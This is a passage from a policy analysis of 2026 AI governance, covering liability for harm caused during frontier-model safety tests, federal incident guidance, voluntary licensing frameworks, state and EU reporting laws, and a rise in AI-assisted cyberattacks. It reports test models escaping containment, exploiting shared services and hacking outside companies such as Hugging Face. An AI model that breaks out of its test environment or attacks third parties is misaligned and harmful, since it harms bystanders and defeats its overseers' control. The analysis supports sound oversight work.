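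A company can therefore admit a problem to its supervisor without risking a fine, while an outsider who was harmed keeps the right to compensation. The American doctrines do nearly the opposite by protecting the government, and sometimes its contractor, from the outsider's claims.

The European rule doesn't make the authority liable for bad guidance or create a new right to compensation, so a victim still needs a claim under existing law. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national negligence law or its equivalent. Article 57(12) also wouldn't apply to tests run outside such a programme, and all of the 2026 incidents appear to have involved tests of that kind.

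### Who should pay

There are good reasons to make the developer pay, because it trained the model, knows the most about it and makes money from it. UK AISI's results partly support this, because the models it tested behaved differently in the same test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful actions in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. If the set-up alone were to blame, the two rates should have been closer. However, the runs were not fully independent, since some models found and reused accounts that an earlier model had left behind, so the true difference between the models may be smaller.

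The argument for making the tester pay is that the tester controls the network, the instructions and the monitoring. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The main objection is that liability could drive away independent testers, when governments want more of them. A small non-profit could not pay for a large accident, and insurance might cost more than the test.

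OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy models, and users each to secure the systems they control. This rule is sensible for preventing accidents, but using it to decide who pays for them would favour OpenAI, because a developer could blame weak security at the company its model had attacked.

To compare these positions, suppose a test has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm to strangers, an expected loss of $500,000. Either the tester or the developer, acting alone, could cut the chance to 0.1 percent and the expected loss to $50,000. The tester would have to spend $100,000 to isolate its network, while the developer would have to spend $400,000 to retrain the model.

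The precaution prevents $450,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking at either price, but the tester's version costs much less. Each party compares its own cost of taking the precaution with the share of the $450,000 it would otherwise have to pay.

| Who pays for the harm | Who takes the precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected harm remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester pays everything | Tester | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
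| Tester is immune, developer pays everything | Developer | $400,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Each pays half | Tester | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Tester pays 15%, developer 85% | Nobody | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Both are immune | Nobody | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Giving the tester immunity triples the total cost, because the tester no longer saves anything by spending the $100,000, so the developer has to spend $400,000 instead. If the developer is also protected, for example by the contractor defence, neither has a financial reason to act, and strangers bear the whole $500,000.

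Splitting the cost of the harm prevents it only if one party's share is large enough to make that party act. The tester acts if it must pay more than about 22 percent of the harm (100,000 ÷ 450,000), and the developer acts alone only if it must pay more than about 89 percent. Neither acts when the tester's share is between 11 and 22 percent. With a 15 percent share, the tester would spend $100,000 to save $67,500, and the developer would spend $400,000 to save $382,500. A rule that makes the tester pay a small share can therefore produce worse results than one that makes the developer pay everything.

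The developer and the tester could also bargain. A developer that had to pay for all the harm could refuse to lend its model until the tester isolated its network. This would restore the cheaper solution even if the tester was immune, provided the developer could check that the network was isolated. Checking is difficult when the test is classified. A developer that fears export controls if it refuses to take part would also struggle to insist on conditions.

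Making a federal agency liable might change its behaviour less than the table suggests, because Federal Tort Claims Act awards of more than $2,500 come from a central government fund, not the agency's budget. The stranger would be paid, which is reason enough to narrow the immunity, but the agency's managers might see the $100,000 precaution as a cost with no matching saving. They would have a stronger reason to be careful if the agency had to repay the fund.

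Liability can also discourage companies from sharing information. Anthropic's July report lists monitoring and checks that it and Irregular could have carried out, which is useful to other testers but also to a plaintiff's lawyer. Victims may depend on such disclosures to learn what happened, since two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing and Hugging Face could not identify its attacker. If disclosure mainly brings lawsuits, a company that finds an old incident in its records has a reason to stop looking for more. The European approach suggests a compromise, in which a company that reports promptly avoids fines but still compensates the people it harmed.

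The fairest arrangement for outsiders harmed by a test would be to let them claim the full amount from either the developer or the tester. A hacked business can't be expected to find out which of the two companies misunderstood a network setting. The developer and tester can agree by contract how to divide the bill before the test starts, when they know which precautions each can take and at what price.

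### The October guidance as a standard of care

Until October 2026, a court deciding whether a tester had been careless would have had no detailed federal guidance on such tests to consult. On 16 October the government published some. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and CAISI, which wrote the guidance for NIST, now has the term in its name too.)

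The guidance defines a control incident as one in which a model takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is affected. If an attacker tricks a model into misbehaving, the guidance treats the action as instructed, and not as a control incident. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. By these definitions, the internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, was probably already a control incident.

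Several of the practices correspond closely to what went wrong over the summer:

| Practice | Where it would have applied |
|---|---|
| Limit network access, where possible to an approved list of addresses | UK AISI allowed open internet access; Anthropic's environments had it by mistake |
| Tell models clearly what is in and out of bounds | Anthropic's instructions did not say which systems were in bounds, and UK AISI's did not restrict what models could do on the internet |
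| Assume that models will often find and exploit weaknesses | OpenAI relied on a shared internal service that its models exploited |
| Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed its tests, and its models got out again |
| Set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders | Hugging Face did not know which developer to contact |

The guidance also recommends outside auditors. Johnson notes that, under the guidance, company executives would hear about the risks and then take a more personal part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Two testers had begun their own changes by then. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that UK AISI was building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and that OpenAI and Irregular were writing a paper on safe testing.

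Because the practices are voluntary, ignoring them is not illegal in itself. But American courts often accept published standards as evidence of what a careful company would do. A victim could show a jury that three federal agencies recommended an approved list of addresses and the developer didn't use one. A developer that had followed all ten practices would have a respectable defence, but not a complete one, because a court can still expect it to take a cheap and obvious precaution that the guidance omits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them.

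The guidance came too late to be strong evidence about the July incidents, but it draws heavily on older cybersecurity standards that a victim could rely on. For example, limiting a program's access to what it needs was standard advice long before any model could hack.

For tests run by the US government, the guidance has much less legal force. Under *Berkovitz*, an agency loses its discretionary immunity when an employee breaks a specific, binding rule, but the guidance's practices are voluntary. The NSA and CAISI therefore helped write a standard that victims can use against OpenAI but would struggle to use against either agency. Either agency could fix this by adopting the ten practices as binding rules for its own staff. A developer could also require the practices by contract before handing over a model, and the contract could let injured outsiders enforce them.

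## August to November 2026: an unpublished framework and rival plans for dividing responsibility

The terms on which a developer lends a model to an agency depend partly on the voluntary framework that the June 2026 order required by 1 August. The government has finished the framework but not published it. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps. Outsiders have had to infer the framework's contents from the order's text and from how officials have treated particular models.

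### What the framework leaves unanswered

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, would judge the framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it. The first five rows of this table follow De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The last row covers leaks and damage.

| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
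| Which models does it cover? | The NSA decides, using a classified test | The threshold, and which skills count towards it |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Whether officials can extend it, and what happens when time runs out |
| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations had it by August | How officials chose them |
| Can a developer appeal? | Nothing | Whether any appeal exists |
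| What will the public learn? | The order requires no public report | Whether agencies will release even yearly totals |
| Who pays for a leak or damage? | The order calls for "appropriate" protections | The protections themselves, and any promise to pay |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 illustrates the problem with the second question. Its limited preview began on 26 June, and the administration reportedly cleared a wide launch on 8 July. The order's 30 days run before partners get a model, but OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 during those 12 days. Even a strict 30-day limit would therefore not have applied to the delay before the public release.

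De Mooy accepts that governments should review models with advanced hacking skills and keep some technical details secret. She compares the framework with older export rules on encryption. Under those rules, the government kept its own methods classified but published the key length that triggered controls, so a company could work out its obligations in advance.

The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, but a developer has to test a model to learn how well it hacks, and could train it to score just below a public threshold. Training computation is easier to measure. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and some American proposals use 10²⁶. De Mooy warns that a developer could stay under such a limit, or add dangerous skills afterwards with a little more training, so she would use the limit only to select models for closer examination.

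Her other proposals would reveal much less, and none would expose test questions. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Developers would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. The agencies would publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. The automatic release is the riskiest part, because an understaffed agency might run out of time on a dangerous model, or a developer might answer its questions slowly. Pausing the review period while the agency waits for the developer would solve the problem of slow answers but not the staff shortage.

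### Whether it amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls the framework voluntary in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but he thinks several steps together did, including the export controls on Anthropic's models, the request to limit GPT-5.6, and the secret framework itself. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reaches the same conclusion about the June restrictions.

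The order's design also gives companies reasons to take part even without a threat. hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government helps choose the partners that receive a model early, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Because the test is classified, a developer must also approach the government to find out whether its model is covered.

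*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two unnamed people who said that officials were deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Section 3 of the order supports that answer, since it disclaims any mandatory licence. De Mooy, who criticises the framework, agrees that an executive order cannot force companies to hand over models unless an existing law gives it that power.

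In an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission in advance, officials can refuse it, and going ahead without it is illegal. The June letter to Anthropic met all three conditions for exports, and in practice it also ended domestic sales. The GPT-5.6 preview met the first two in practice, but no public document says what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. For most later models, no public information establishes whether the developer needed permission.

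The record therefore supports the claim that the administration has controlled particular releases, but not the broader claim that every frontier model now needs its approval. Kessler, the Commerce Department's export-control chief, testified that his bureau could restrict companies that ignored the voluntary route, which makes Conner's account more plausible. If a developer released a covered model without review and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence against Conner's account.

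Conner also fears favouritism. He imagines the government giving early access to one political party's national committee and not the other's, or holding back one company's model while a rival's goes ahead. He has no evidence that either has happened, and he allows that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. But with no published criteria, an outsider could not detect favouritism.

Calling the process voluntary also makes it harder to challenge. A company that is refused a licence can challenge the refusal in court, but one that agrees to a request usually has no decision to challenge. Decisions under export controls are only slightly easier to challenge, because Congress exempted most of them from the ordinary rules on judicial review. According to Conner, several senators have written to the administration for details of the framework. In October, Conner was still asking in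 *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### American testers before British ones

That last question had become urgent in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior US official said this had been the policy with "every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was fairly new, because UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and shared the results with the American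 institute.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and offered it only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September the company launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, UK AISI would not get access to test them. But all three had launched two days before Politico's report, so the institute could presumably have tested them as an ordinary customer. It would mainly have missed the chance to test them before release and to test any versions with reduced safeguards.

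The administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relays the Telegraph's claim that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had responded to Reuters by publication. If the report is right, an informal request restricted British access and another informal decision restored it, so the administration could restrict it again in the same way.

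Suppose a developer has a model ready for testers on 1 September and plans to release it on 1 October. If the American and British testers start together, each has 30 days. If the Americans go first and take 20 days, the British have 10, and if the Americans take all 30, the British get the model on the day the public does. The developer isn't obliged to postpone the release to give them more time, and would lose sales if it did.

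British defenders would have less chance to prepare. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI, so a delay there could affect them too. When an American partner uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software, the fix eventually reaches British users as well. But that does not help a hospital in Leeds with its own records system, and attackers can study a published fix to learn how to break into computers without it.

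American users would also be worse off if British testers started late, because more weaknesses like those UK AISI found in OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 would remain when customers in both countries got the model.

The best argument for testing in the United States first is that a model may find a serious flaw in an American government system, and officials need time to fix it before others learn of it. The developer could withhold that finding from the British and still give them access to the model, though they might use it to find the same flaw. The risk of stolen weights is a weaker argument, because no public account describes a developer giving UK AISI a copy of the weights. A short delay to fix a specific flaw seems easier to justify than a rule that every new model be tested in the United States first.

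### Six signatures

On 29 September, five days after Politico's report, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page pledge. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA. The pledge is known both as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

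1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into systems it should not touch.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

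Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the pledge and circulated the draft. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. That leaves a considerable gap, because both companies run cloud services on which customers use other developers' models.

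The pledge has no deadline or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It may also have a slight legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include a developer that advertised the four layers without having them.

One advantage of the pledge is that companies can start on it without waiting for Congress. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls this kind of self-regulation a positive step in many ways, although it leaves other questions open. The fourth layer also addresses a real problem. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.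 Directors who heard such concerns directly might have stopped the tests.

Companies' patchy record on the 2023 White House commitments is less encouraging. The new pledge includes an outside audit, which should help, but the auditor reports to the company's board, not to the government or the public. The four points also don't cover notifying or compensating an outsider whose systems a model has damaged.

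### A task force without CISA

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted CISA's absence.

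The task force's first major statement came within a week. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. On 9 October the task force responded that all AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement called this duty "not optional" but did not explain how the government would enforce it.

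The statement cited no law imposing such a duty. It referred to the agreement the companies had signed in September, but none of that agreement's four points covers reporting incidents to the government. The demand is therefore best understood as political pressure, which may still work on companies that remember the June export controls. It also doesn't define "incident", so a developer that took the word literally might report every odd action in millions of test runs, while a less cautious one might report only a break-in that the victim had already noticed.

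The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force would ask the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks, including those to critical infrastructure. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

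If the Pentagon ran the new reporting system, a developer that reported a hacker to Michael's office might lack the 2015 sharing law's immunity from suit, unless the system sent reports through the Department of Homeland Security's channel or Congress changed the law. The warnings would also have to reach hospitals and water companies, where CISA already has contacts. Leaving CISA out would mean either building a second network or bringing the agency in later.

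### Who would test, block and report

Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. But companies, states and advocates have produced several plans. The table compares the main written plans with the two voluntary arrangements.

| Plan | Who tests | Who could stop a release | What goes to the authorities | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | Agencies, with the NSA deciding which models are covered | Nobody, formally | Not public | Voluntary |
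| Joint Commitment | The company and an outside auditor | The company | Nothing in the four points | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent registered evaluators | A federal judge | Imminent catastrophic risks, within 72 hours of the end of an evaluation | Binding if Congress passed it |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
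| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Nobody | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | The Commission | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Much of the debate is about who may stop a release, but that power would have prevented few if any of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests. Early reports of the first break-ins might have led other testers to check their own networks.

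### Anthropic's bill and the case for a court

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge would decide whether to block the model, according to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

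Giving the decision to a judge would answer Conner's main worry, because officials would have to produce evidence and could not hold back a model just because they disliked the company. The process need not be slow, since federal courts can issue emergency orders within a day or so.

The standard of proof is a much bigger obstacle. Under this bill, the government would have struggled to justify the June shutdown of Fable, because weaker models could find the same flaws. A worm like WannaCry might well do a billion dollars of damage, but officials would have to persuade a judge that such an attack was imminent before anyone had launched it. The bill's numbers come from SB 53, which uses them to help define the risks that a developer must plan for and disclose. They may be sensible for that purpose but far too high as a threshold for government action.

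The reporting rule would also allow long delays. Evaluators would have 72 hours from completing their assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, so one who found a danger on the first day of a six-week assessment could wait more than six weeks and still comply. Counting the 72 hours from when the evaluator finds the danger would fix this.

Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator would still know that it might lose next year's contract over a harsh one. The Commerce Department could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators to companies.

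Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). He argues that Anthropic's version could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to rewrite part of the bill after the criticism.

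### A power to say no

Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as it disclosed the decision, courts could review it and perhaps Congress could override it. He describes the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address these issues. His approach would let officials act on weaker evidence than Anthropic's bill requires. The objection is that a temporary restriction can do most of its damage before a court hears the case. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and the government lifted its controls a week after the first lawsuit.

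*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes a stricter system that would make testing compulsory and keep any model that failed off the market. It argues that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, which nobody would accept in other industries with comparable dangers. That is hard to dispute, but the paper puts CAISI's budget at only $15 million. If companies kept releasing six models every three months, CAISI could spend at most $625,000 on each, even if it did nothing else. Compulsory review on that budget would probably produce either long queues or superficial tests.

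### State laws and European law

California's SB 53 shows how much the reach of a reporting law depends on its definition of an incident. The law covers the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that meets the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it unless the rule on deception applied. The law also would not require a developer to report that a foreign government had stolen its best model if the theft killed or injured nobody.

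The case for such a narrow law is that it is easy to follow and doesn't overwhelm a small state office with reports. New York's law is similar but has a much shorter deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants Congress to write both laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law, then stop states from passing their own. Developers would then follow one set of rules instead of several. But if Congress copied California's definition, the federal law would have the same gap for stolen weights, and states couldn't close it.

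European law is broader on this point. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which the Commission interprets to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. A theft of model weights would therefore count even if no one had yet been hurt. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the guidelines containing this interpretation are not binding. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a company five days to report such a breach, but it is not binding either.

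The act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that its research model never went on the market, so the act doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Regulators could answer that the tests included other models and affected real companies. Although the worst known incidents have involved testing, Europe's reporting duty will apply most clearly to models on the market until a court or the Commission settles the question.

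### Who would pay

None of the plans in the table gives an injured outsider a new right to compensation. Fines under the state laws go to the state. In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed civil liability for concealment and recklessness. That would discourage the worst conduct, but a company that never looked for problems would have nothing to conceal and might have no warnings to ignore. Adding a duty to monitor tests would close most of that gap.

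For now the question is mostly left to the courts. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California under the state's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and that the plaintiffs reject the defence that the models acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A ruling against OpenAI would probably do more than any of the voluntary plans to influence how developers divide costs with outside testers, but it would not decide what happens when the tester is a federal agency.

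## September to December 2026: more attacks, and findings too dangerous to publish

Hackers made more use of available AI models while officials and companies argued over who should test new ones. Authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States reported trouble in the autumn, and AI was finding software flaws faster than people could fix them. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which they reported to the US government before telling the public.

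### How much attacks increased

The hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 had to build their own program to control it, but by the autumn of 2026 an attacker could download one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about such programs on 24 November. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* calls them "agentic offensive frameworks". Their makers meant them for security testing, and they connect a model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack with little help.

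The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people do, but exploit no new kinds of weakness. He gives no figures, so the size of the rise is hard to judge. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key, rather than the new flaws.

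Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They reported 303 in all of September and an average of about 190 a month from April to August. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

These figures come from Japan's privacy regulator and exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher. But they count reports, not attacks, and one break-in at a contractor may lead several of its clients to report. They also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but that claim is much less precise than the count.

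*Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan* (2026) also cites a private count by MM Research Institute, which put the total for October and November at 460 million, 70 times the figure for the same months of 2025. The institute appears to count exposed records rather than attacks. A single breach at an email delivery company exposed 81 million addresses, or 12 percent of the total for the first 11 months of the year. The regulator's fivefold increase in the daily figure is therefore a better guide to the growth in attacks.

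The American warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came on 5 December. It describes campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement, and focuses on one framework, ARTEX. The FBI did not say how many incidents there were or which agencies were attacked. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) adds that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

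The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but a search of internet crawl data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which relays that count, cautions that some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

Victims' descriptions are weaker evidence. *Cobalt Strike revokes all licenses after hack* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Fortra, which sells the security-testing tool Cobalt Strike, called a break-in it detected on 30 November an "AI-driven cybersecurity event" but gave no other details. A company has some reason to blame AI, because that makes a breach sound harder to prevent. The NCSC thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

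The evidence from the three countries makes a real increase very likely, and the timing fits the spread of the frameworks. But nobody has published a count of AI-assisted attacks that would show how large the increase was.

### What shared access could have done

The NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An illegal reseller buys or steals access to a commercial model and resells it. Sharing information with developers helps much more against resold accounts than against open models.

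*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that developers have no logs of an attacker who runs an open model on his own machine, and that he can easily remove any safeguards it has. Early government access to the next Claude or GPT would not have stopped him.

Testers could still have prepared defenders for such attacks. ARTEX came out in July, and anyone could have run it with an open model on a practice network and recorded what it did. The FBI issued its first alert about it on 13 November, but criminals had been using it since at least August. The FBI drew the signs of an attack that it published from its investigations and from reports it received, so they came too late for the first victims. A testing institute that tried each new framework as it appeared could have published similar signs months earlier, without any company's permission.

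With a resold account, the developer does have logs, but the reseller can hide the attacker among many other customers. If the attacker sends 400 suspicious requests and the reseller spreads them over 20 accounts, each account shows only 20, which may be too few to prompt an investigation. If a victim or an agency supplied the times of the attack, the developer could trace one account and then look for the other 19. Closing only the first account would achieve little, because the reseller would move the attacker to another.

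The NCSC's warning does not establish how many attackers used resold accounts and how many used open models. If most used resold accounts, developers and agencies missed a good opportunity to work together to stop them, but if most used open models, earlier testing and better ordinary security would have helped the most.

The December warning lists about 100 internet addresses but advises defenders to check them before blocking any, because cloud companies may since have reassigned them to harmless users. It also lists behavioural signs that should stay useful for longer, including very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that fail and immediate use of newly found passwords. The frameworks are easy to detect for now, but the NCSC expects that future ones might be harder to detect.

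David Imbordino, who directs cybersecurity at the NSA, wants agencies to share information sooner, even when they are less sure of it. Stephanie Crowe, who leads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, emphasised telling companies how the government had used their information and whether it helped. Both spoke at a conference covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*. Sharing sooner helps against attacks that take minutes, but Imbordino's approach will produce more of the false alarms that companies complained about in CISA's automated system. Crowe's approach would help agencies find out which of their warnings were wrong.

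Experts had already ranked information sharing highly. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* placed it second in importance among measures to make AI more secure, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. Information sharing ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, while an online hub for security tools and guidance ranked first and plans for responding to incidents ranked third.

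The rankings came from structured interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, followed by an expert workshop. They reflect informed opinion and do not measure how many attacks sharing prevents. They also don't show how far the second and sixth items were behind the first.

Some of the authors had commercial interests in the results. Irregular, which built the test environments in Anthropic's hacking incidents, sells security testing and helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for top-level security testing came second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this conflict, and its reviewers, who had no such interests, received the disclosure before they started. The disclosure doesn't list information sharing among the recommendations that would benefit Irregular's business, so there is less reason to doubt its ranking.

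### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The June 2026 order created a different kind of exchange, for flaws instead of attacks. Section 2(d), in the text published by the White House, made the Treasury responsible for forming an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has four main tasks:

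1. It divides up the scanning. If ten companies search the same free software library with similar models, nine of them may be wasting their time, while nobody searches another library.
2. It finds flaws and checks that reported ones are real, since models also raise false alarms.
3. It ranks repairs, so that maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first.
4. It coordinates the distribution of patches to the organisations that need them.

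The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It can coordinate repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection is especially important because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

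A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. The government does not appear to have published any results since. To judge whether Gold Eagle is working, outsiders would need to know at least how many flaws it has confirmed, how many of those have patches and how long the patches took.

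The best available figures on repairs come from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent of the total were therefore marked as fixed. If all 217 repairs took place in the seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers were fixing about 31 flaws a month and would need about 13 years to fix the rest at that rate.

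That calculation is not a forecast, because many of the reports may have been recent, some fixes may be missing from the ledger, and maintainers may have judged some flaws too minor to fix. Well-staffed projects can also work much faster. The head of the NCSC said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. The shortage is probably worst in small projects that depend on volunteers, who now receive machine-written reports and still have to check and repair the code themselves.

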